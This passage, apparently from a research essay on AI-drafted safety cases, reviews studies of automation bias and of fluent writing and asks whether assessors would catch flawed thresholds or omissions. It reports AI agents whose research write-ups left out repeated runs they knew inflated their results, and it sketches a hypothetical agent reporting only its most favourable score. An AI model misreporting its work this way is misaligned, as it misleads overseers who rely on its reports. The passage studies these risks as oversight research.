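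The translation test did produce a milder version of this error when the model turned a phrase beginning "Periodic review" into a statement that something "is performed". That still adds a claim, since a heading about reviews does not establish that anyone carries them out. In another item, the model heavily shortened a passage stating that some work "has been undertaken and concluded that" something was the case. A sufficiency judgement usually depends on what people concluded from the work rather than on whether they did it. Bloomfield suggests sending incomplete sentences to a person before a model formalises them, which would deal with the missing verbs but not with the shortened conclusions.

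Research reports provide more direct evidence that models overstate what their results support. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved none.

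Both models' reports gave a better impression than the work justified. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. The problem was what the reports left out, though Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue.

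The same thing could happen in a safety case. Suppose an AI agent runs the 60 tasks on model M ten times, gets scores between 20% and 45%, and drafts a report that gives only the 20%. An assessor who checked the figure against the log of that run would find nothing wrong, but the claim that the tests support the conclusion would still be badly misleading.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar weakness when it gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. One recurring failure was poor judgement about the standard for publishable research. Deciding that a paper is ready to publish is a sufficiency judgement, though conference reviewers and safety case assessors apply very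 different standards.

These are small studies of a few research problems, and in both the agents were trying to succeed at a task. A model that drafts a safety case might behave differently, especially if its instructions reward it for finding weaknesses. But a developer that wants to deploy a product could easily give it the opposite incentive. Owen and Bye also had access to the models' transcripts, which recorded the repeated runs and the reasons for them. An assessor who receives only the finished draft would have to know to ask for those records.

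## Whether expert reviewers defer to machine advice

A bad threshold or a missing hazard in an AI draft does lasting harm only if the assessor lets it through. There is little direct evidence on how often assessors of safety arguments let such errors through. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave students, pilots and doctors a short piece of machine advice, such as an alert, a label or a recommended action, that the experimenters knew to be right or wrong. Wrong advice usually led some people into errors they would have avoided alone. Experts tended to resist it better than novices, but rarely completely.

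### The cockpit experiments

In the founding study, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people become less watchful when a machine is also monitoring. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

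The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. One aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

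On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave the right instruction 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. This complicates Lijo's explanation that reviewers check less because they believe a draft is better than it is. Beliefs did make some difference, since students who suspected more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the students still relied on the aid a lot despite underestimating it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

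In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced the number of unprompted events that students missed.

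Pilots made mistakes similar to those of students in a psychology experiment, who are poor stand-ins for professionals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer. Other researchers found that 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

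Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots, when asked how they had reached their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This weakens one of the safeguards Stein sees in slow regulatory review, the requirement that reviewers write down their reasons. An assessor who writes "I confirmed that the tests cover the relevant uses" after reaching a verdict may be sincere but wrong about what they checked.

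### A better average with worse failures

The aid in the first experiment nevertheless improved the students' overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67. Breaking these totals down shows how that happened:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
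| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 6.0 is the unaided students' total minus the other two figures, because Skitka does not report it directly. The scoring also differed between rows. For the six unprompted events, any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. This may explain why the unaided students seem to do so much better on those events than on the other 88.

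With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong, a net improvement of about 5. If all errors matter equally, the aid is worth having. But if an error on the last 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as an error on the first 88 (11.18 / 6.19), students are better off without it.

Safety arguments could easily exceed that ratio. Suppose an AI draft helps an assessor correct 11 minor errors, such as wrong page references and miscounted test runs, but leads the same assessor to miss six hazards. The final document would contain fewer errors, but the system it describes would be more dangerous. A developer who reported only the average improvement would be accurate about the document, but that figure would be no guide to the system's safety.

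The aided students' score of 88.67 was also almost the same as the aid's own, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. The students had the information to do better, since they could see accurate gauges throughout. They are a real example of people adding very little to a machine's work, as Siddique's illustrative reviewer does, though the students' task was far simpler.

### When advice is hard to check

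The effect is usually smaller in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on systems that support clinical decisions. Most of the research found that the systems improved performance overall, but wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. If 20 in 100 clinicians would make a mistake on their own, about 25 would make it after receiving wrong advice. Stein cites studies in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, and an experiment in which junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers manipulated the system's output.

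Goddard and colleagues also identified conditions that make people rely less on wrong advice, such as having the system provide information instead of recommending a decision. In the invented draft about model M, "completed 12 of 60 test tasks" is information, while "well below the 50% level of concern" comes close to a recommendation. An assessor might therefore judge the result more independently if the draft gave only the score.

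Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review asked whether people defer to machines only because they are too busy with other things, as Skitka's students were with a joystick. According to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), the review found that people also defer when they have only one task, and that the mental effort a task demands matters more than the number of tasks. In particular, the harder it is to verify that a machine is right, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

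Lyell and Coiera's finding may be the most important in the older research for assessors, because an embedded judgement, such as whether 60 tasks are enough, is much harder to verify than a test score. If the finding carries over to safety arguments, assessors will readily correct a wrong score but accept a wrong judgement that 60 tasks are enough.

Safety assessors may be less likely than participants in these experiments to defer to a machine when they cannot check its claims. Participants generally have to give an answer, so trusting the machine is a natural way to finish the task. An assessor who cannot verify a claim can instead object that the developer has not supported it, as METR did with part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Difficulty of verification is dangerous mainly for an assessor who does not notice that a claim needs checking, or who feels obliged to reach a verdict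 anyway.

### Accurate advice, biased advice and explanations

The study of American clinicians mentioned earlier is one of the best tests of trained professionals, because it measured their accuracy without AI as well as with good and bad advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each saw short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw images meant to show the basis for the model's predictions.

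| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

When shown without explanations, the biased model's predictions raised the clinicians' error rate from 27.0% to 38.3%, a relative increase of about 42%. Biased predictions reduced accuracy about four times as much as standard ones improved it. If both effects held in any mix of cases, the AI would do more harm than good once its predictions were biased for about a fifth of patients.

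The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who looked closely could have seen that the model was diagnosing lung and heart problems from bones. But accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points higher with the explanations than without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out that the explanations restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

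Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants found that explanations often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are very technical, demanding or simplistic can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. This is a problem for safety cases, which depend on explanation.

But a written argument may work better than a highlighted X-ray because a reader can follow its steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation,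 a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Showing the plain diagnosis or the ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

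Their figures on wrong advice do not fit that explanation well. When GPT-4 was wrong in both its diagnosis and its explanation, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, against 15 when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where the versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this removed many of the cases in which advice could make the most difference. The radiologists may have received better advice, or accepted good advice more readily.

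The radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses when they were shown only one diagnosis. When they were shown a ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The list's first choice was wrong more often than the single diagnosis, so these cases may also have been harder. Still, reviewers might be less critical of a draft that lists several possible thresholds and recommends one than of a draft that gives a single figure, even though the list might look more open-minded.

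Good advice from a language model can be very useful to doctors. In a trial on chest pain that Stein describes, help from GPT-4 raised their accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But wrong advice can do harm. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version of the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version was error-free. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the training did not remove the problem, but how much it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

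### Whether experience protects reviewers

The experiment most similar to suggesting a threshold to an assessor comes from breast screening. Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories, known as BI-RADS, by how suspicious they look. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors, groups these categories by what they mean for treatment: 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is a grey zone, and 4 and 5 are malignant. Moving a scan from 3 to 4 can therefore change what happens to the patient, much as lowering M's level of concern from 50% to 15% would make an acceptable result unacceptable.

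Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten were all correct, which established the system's credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel. In some of the scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a vessel as a possible aneurysm. The results differ sharply for the most experienced readers:

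| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion, but false findings did not affect the ratings of very experienced readers in the aneurysm study. Part of this contrast comes from the different comparisons the studies made. Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the radiologists performed without suggestions, so the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these radiologists would have scored 65% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their score by about 17 points and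 wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The aneurysm study measured the harm directly, but each of its figures comes from only 30 readings.

The aneurysm readers also faced false alarms, which an expert can dismiss by looking at the marked spot and recognising a normal vessel. An AI draft written to support deployment is more likely to err by offering false reassurance, and if it omits a class of users, reviewers have no marked spot to check. The result is encouraging evidence that experts can reject a wrong claim they are shown, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice an omission.

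Machine advice can also affect people without changing their verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. When they changed a category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

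Something similar could happen with a sufficiency judgement. An assessor who already leans towards accepting that M is safe may read in the draft that "the 60 tasks cover enough to support this conclusion" and feel sure enough not to ask for more tests. The assessor's verdict stays the same, so an experiment that counted only changed verdicts would find no effect, even though the draft led the assessor to skip tests that might have changed the verdict.

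### How far the results carry over to safety arguments

Assessors have far more time than most of the people in these experiments. A gauge in Skitka's simulator stayed in the red for ten seconds, whereas an outside reviewer of an Anthropic risk report has 30 days. Time alone does not remove the bias, though. The clinicians in Jabbour's study answered a survey away from the pressures of a hospital ward, and biased predictions still misled them. Assessors gain little from spending the extra weeks rereading the same document, but they can use the time to do things the clinicians could not, such as asking for the full test logs, rerunning an analysis or consulting a colleague who has not read the draft.

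Radiologists build expertise by reading large numbers of scans, and later tests often show whether a diagnosis was right. Developers have published only a handful of safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI, so nobody has had comparable practice in reviewing them. A specialist in testing language models may be an expert on whether M received enough help with each task but have little experience judging how low the threshold for concern should be. If the radiology results apply here, a wrong suggestion about the threshold would influence that person more than a wrong claim about the test.

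Every experiment described here also had a correct answer, whereas there may be no correct value for a threshold such as 50%. This could make assessors defer more. Goddard and colleagues found that people rely less on a machine when they are confident in their own decision, and few assessors will be confident that the right threshold is, say, 15%. But it could also make assessors defer less, because professionals who know that a question is open may expect to argue about it. The developer's interest in deployment gives them another reason to argue, which a pilot responding to a cockpit fire warning does not have. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

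Assessors' greatest disadvantage is how little feedback they get. A radiologist who trusts a poor AI may learn of the mistake when a patient returns with cancer. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a major catastrophe as already unacceptable. If an assessor approved 100 models, each with a risk 100 times that limit, and each stayed in use for ten years, there would still be about a 99% chance that no catastrophe occurred. The assessor would then have no reason to suspect that all 100 decisions were wrong.

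People do discover smaller failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. But assessors will get feedback most often on the parts of an AI draft that they can check, such as test scores, quotations and cross-references. If these are consistently right, assessors may reasonably come to trust the model on them, and may then extend that trust to its thresholds and sufficiency judgements, on which it has no track record.

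## Whether fluent writing lowers scrutiny

The machine advice in those experiments was mostly an alert, a label or a short explanation. An assessor of an AI draft reads pages of prose, which can influence a reader in ways that an alert cannot. In experiments with ordinary readers, wording, length and tone all affected what people believed. There is less evidence on expert reviewers, and it is more mixed.

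### Three possible causes of weaker review

Suppose an assessor accepts the draft about model M without asking where the 50% level of concern came from. One possible reason is that the assessor knows a machine wrote the draft and trusts machines. Another is that the paragraph reads well, in which case an equally polished human paragraph would have had the same effect. A third is that a complete draft already existed, so the assessor corrected it instead of thinking about thresholds from scratch.

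Each cause calls for a different remedy. Labelling the draft as AI-written could only help with the first, and a plainer style could only help with the second. Neither would help an assessor who stops thinking about thresholds as soon as a draft supplies one. To tell the causes apart, experimenters need different comparisons:

- **Machine authorship:** everyone reads the same text, but some people believe that a machine wrote it and others that a person did.
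- **Fluency:** people read one of two versions that make the same claims from the same evidence, one of them easier to read.
- **A complete draft:** some people review a draft, while others do the same job without one.

Few experiments make even one of these comparisons cleanly. The study of labelled policy messages described earlier made the first comparison and found that the label had no significant effect on how much readers changed their minds.

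### Why easy reading can make a claim seem true

People often treat a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to process. Hasher and colleagues showed in 1977 that people rate statements they have seen before as truer. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were slightly more likely to call a statement true when it was printed in a colour that stood out from the background. Repetition and colour contrast both make a statement easier to process, but neither is evidence that it is true.

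*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that judging something by how easy it is to take in can work well, as long as ease goes together with the quality a person cares about. Someone who knows nothing else about two statements may do better by trusting the more familiar one than by guessing.

The effect weakens when people learn that ease is a bad guide to truth. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easy ones were mostly false, and they began to judge easy statements as less true. Knowledge can also help if people use it. Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that asking people to judge accuracy on first reading stopped repetition from making falsehoods seem truer later, as long as they knew enough to recognise them as false.

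Assessors are supposed to judge accuracy from the first page, which should protect them against false statements about things they know well. It may not protect them against the 50% threshold, because hardly anyone knows anything that contradicts it. But these experiments used isolated sentences and gave people little else to go on. A safety argument contains evidence and reasoning, and an assessor who examines them has less need to rely on a vague feeling that the text is right.

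### When polish stops being a sign of effort

Before language models, writing polished technical prose usually took education and hours of editing, so readers could treat polish as a rough sign that the author was competent and had put in effort. Zhang and colleagues explain this with costly signalling theory, in which a signal is trustworthy only when it is too hard to fake. When polish takes skill and effort, competent and incompetent authors produce visibly different texts. A language model lets both produce the same text with almost no effort, so polish no longer distinguishes them, though readers may keep relying on it.

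Suppose, for illustration, that half of all development teams analyse their systems carefully, and that 80% of the careful teams and 20% of the careless ones submit a polished safety case. A polished case then has an 80% chance of coming from a careful team. If AI lets 95% of both groups submit polished cases, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before the assessor opened the document. An assessor who still thinks it is 80% will probably ask too few questions.

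The glossy consultants' reports that Haddon-Cave criticised show that polished writing was never as reliable a sign of good safety work as this theory might suggest. AI makes it even less reliable, including in reports from small companies that can't afford consultants.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 81 people to rate fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. Without other cues, readers rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. When a display showed how much verified evidence supported each text, the true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than the fabrications. So readers could not detect the fabrications from the fluent text alone. The experiment doesn't show that fluency misled them, because nobody saw a less fluent version.

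The display worked because the researchers had set it to the right answer every time. They also built an automatic version and tested it on 200 AI-written answers. The amount of supporting material it found online distinguished true answers from false ones no better than chance, partly because popular misconceptions have many sources too. A draft safety case with a reference after every claim could mislead an assessor in the same way.

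A model's tone can also change when the evidence does not. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business scenarios in which a correlation did not establish a cause. When the prompt invited academic scrutiny, between 92% and 100% of each model's answers declined to draw a causal conclusion and explained why. When the prompt asked for practical advice on the same facts, only 7% to 18% did. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored most of the caution. A developer who asks for a section that supports deployment is making a practical request, and may get a more confident text than the same model would write for a sceptic.

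Rewriting can have a similar effect. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment that passed scientific texts from one AI to the next about a hundred times. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, even when the original was full of hedges. They also thought the final versions expressed a more suitable level of confidence, with the average rating for the hedged text rising from 3.72 to 4.74. The rewriting had less effect on what readers said they would do. A safety case goes through fewer rewrites, but even one can remove a qualification such as "on the tasks we tried".

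### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answer from the accompanying explanation. Across two experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more confidence in the right answer about 59% or 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities would have favoured the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

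The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on that test with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

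People were also much less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates followed the truth more closely. It is encouraging that readers pay attention to hedges, but this also makes the results on lost caution more worrying. If the draft about M said "we are unsure whether 60 tasks are enough", an assessor would probably look harder at the tests, but a model asked to support deployment may leave that sentence out.

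These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might use a longer explanation to find the faulty step. Length also differs from fluency, since a longer text gives more reasons and may look more thorough without being easier to read. In safety cases, length may be more dangerous than fluency, because an assessor who cannot check every page may take the number of pages as a sign of care.

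### Separating the text from its label

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating the causes. In it, 297 people with a computer science background each edited three scientific abstracts, using excerpts from the underlying papers. Some received the published, human-written abstracts and others GPT-4o's versions. Half of each group learned whether a human or an AI had written the text. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The reviewers, 159 people with research training, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing the edited version's origin.

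| Abstract | What the editor knew | Average edit, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Nothing about its source | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | A human wrote it | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | Nothing about its source | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | An AI wrote it | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors did not know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts. They also rated those abstracts more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found more readable. Trust in AI and experience with it made little difference. These results suggest that the editors were responding to the text rather than to their beliefs about AI.

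Editors who were told that an AI had written the abstract changed slightly less of it than those who weren't told, though the difference may be due to chance. Reviewers accepted more of the abstracts from the informed editors. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to careful editing, but this difference may also be due to chance.

Editors with doctorates made larger changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones, while those with bachelor's or master's degrees did the opposite. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the oddities of AI prose, whereas less experienced ones mistake its smoothness for quality. Experienced assessors might have some of the same protection, although someone who notices odd prose may still overlook a missing hazard.

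Light editing is also weak evidence of poor scrutiny, because the AI abstracts may have needed less work. Reviewers accepted them about as often as the human ones. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether light editing let anything harmful through. They also measured readability without varying it, so some other feature of the AI text could explain the lighter editing. Every editor began with a complete abstract, so the experiment did not test the effect of having a draft at all.

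### What reviewers leave in AI drafts

The physicians mentioned earlier, who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, had a task more like an assessor's. They knew the subject, were responsible for the result, and some of the drafts contained planted flaws. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated messages with AI-written replies. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

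Each of the four flawed draft replies was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. These ratings had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted flaw.

This is direct evidence that trained professionals can leave serious errors in short AI drafts, but it does not show why. No physicians wrote replies without a draft, and none reviewed drafts written by colleagues, so machine authorship, fluent prose or the presence of any draft could explain the result. Hurry or boredom could also explain it. Physicians who wrote all 18 replies themselves might also have made mistakes, perhaps different ones.

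Clinicians rely less on AI drafts in daily practice than this simulation might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. The drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own messages and did not reliably save time. Researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations at a rural health system concluded that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

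Assessors can't throw a bad draft away and write two sentences of their own, as clinicians can, because the draft is what they are reviewing. Rejecting a whole safety case is also a much bigger step than deleting a message.

Heavy editing also doesn't prove that someone has questioned the draft's assumptions. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI-written audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. In a clip from the film *Tangled*, one editor added an action the draft had left out but kept the draft's term for Rapunzel, "the woman". Most editors also left some subtle errors, especially about where things were. An assessor could similarly add a missing test to the draft about M but still compare its result with the same unexplained 50%.

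### Writing with a model and reading its work

People who write with a model may be more exposed to its influence than people who read the result. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions as they typed, generated by a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

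This design is strong because it includes people who had no AI text and compares two equally fluent AI assistants that argued for opposite sides. Any difference between the groups using those assistants must come from what the assistants suggested.

In any given sentence, people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue for the view in its suggestions. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting everything. Haste explained only part of the effect. Writers who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still moved towards that view, though less than those who rushed.

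The views people gave in a later survey shifted too. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant's suggestions favored that view. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with it, 10% called the suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

A larger follow-up, Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics were closer to public policy and included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal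 attitudes*. Suggestions shown while people wrote changed their views more than ready-made arguments did.

That last result suggests that the risk differs between a safety case's author and its assessor. An engineer who accepts a model's wording sentence by sentence may come to believe that 60 tasks are enough, then sincerely defend the claim when an assessor questions it. The assessor, who only reads the finished argument, should be influenced less. That advantage would shrink if the assessor used a model to help write the review.

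Members of the public writing about social media have little at stake, and they lack the test results an engineer can consult. But the experiments had no correct answer to look up, and in that respect they resemble a dispute over a threshold more closely than the medical studies do. People could change their views a lot without making an identifiable mistake.

### Distrust of polish and the benefits of clear writing

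Some readers, such as the editors with doctorates, do treat polish as a warning. But people who look for signs of AI writing often rely on the wrong ones. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one human-written and one AI-written. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback after each guess weakened this tendency. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could not reliably identify AI-written research abstracts either. One praised an AI's text as the work of "a well educated researcher", and another attributed a human author's complicated phrases to a language model.

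Fluency could weaken readers' distrust of machines by hiding that a machine was involved. A reader who distrusts AI text but expects it to be clumsy will read a polished draft as if a competent colleague had written it.

Clear writing can also make errors easier to find, and the best evidence for this comes from law. American courts issue default judgments when a defendant does not respond to a claim, and someone must check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to review debt collection cases, then randomly assigned some an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict and a short explanation, with quotations or tables from the case file that the students could open and check.

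Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging requirements and worked about 26% faster. They gained most on tasks that required searching many pages for a fact, and made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the sum requested did not match the original complaint, compared with 11 for students without the assistant. Some accepted the assistant's wrong verdicts on points that unaided students got right, but as a group they caught most of its mistakes.

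The quotations may have made the difference. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while explanations that helped people check the answer reduced it. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original text, which they can skip if they rely on a summary.

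So a draft can be easy to read but hard to check. If the draft about M had to link each figure to its source, the 20% would link to the test log, but the 50% would have no source to link to, and reviewers would have an obvious reason to ask about it. Smoother wording would only make the missing source harder to notice.

The law students had a large advantage over a safety assessor, though. Statute and court procedure had already fixed the seven requirements and what counted as meeting them, including a four-year time limit, so the students did not have to judge whether the list was complete or the limit was right. The experiment shows that a well-sourced AI text can improve review of claims against a settled standard, but frontier AI mostly lacks such a standard.

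### The missing experiment on safety arguments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring which bad judgements assessors accept when they review AI-drafted safety arguments. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but none of the clinical studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

Several studies come close to testing whether fluent writing lowers scrutiny. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) builds on work in which people scored 171 AI-written defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They gave each part of a defeater 0 points if it was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific. These scores measure how good the defeaters seemed to reviewers,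 so a fluent but mistaken defeater could score well. Yu and colleagues instead had language models review assurance cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws advice on procedure from an outside review of a real frontier safety case, but does not compare AI drafting with human drafting.

The Idaho trial could not test whether fluent prose lowers scrutiny because its AI-written chapter was too rough, although it had the right kind of reader and nearly the right kind of document.

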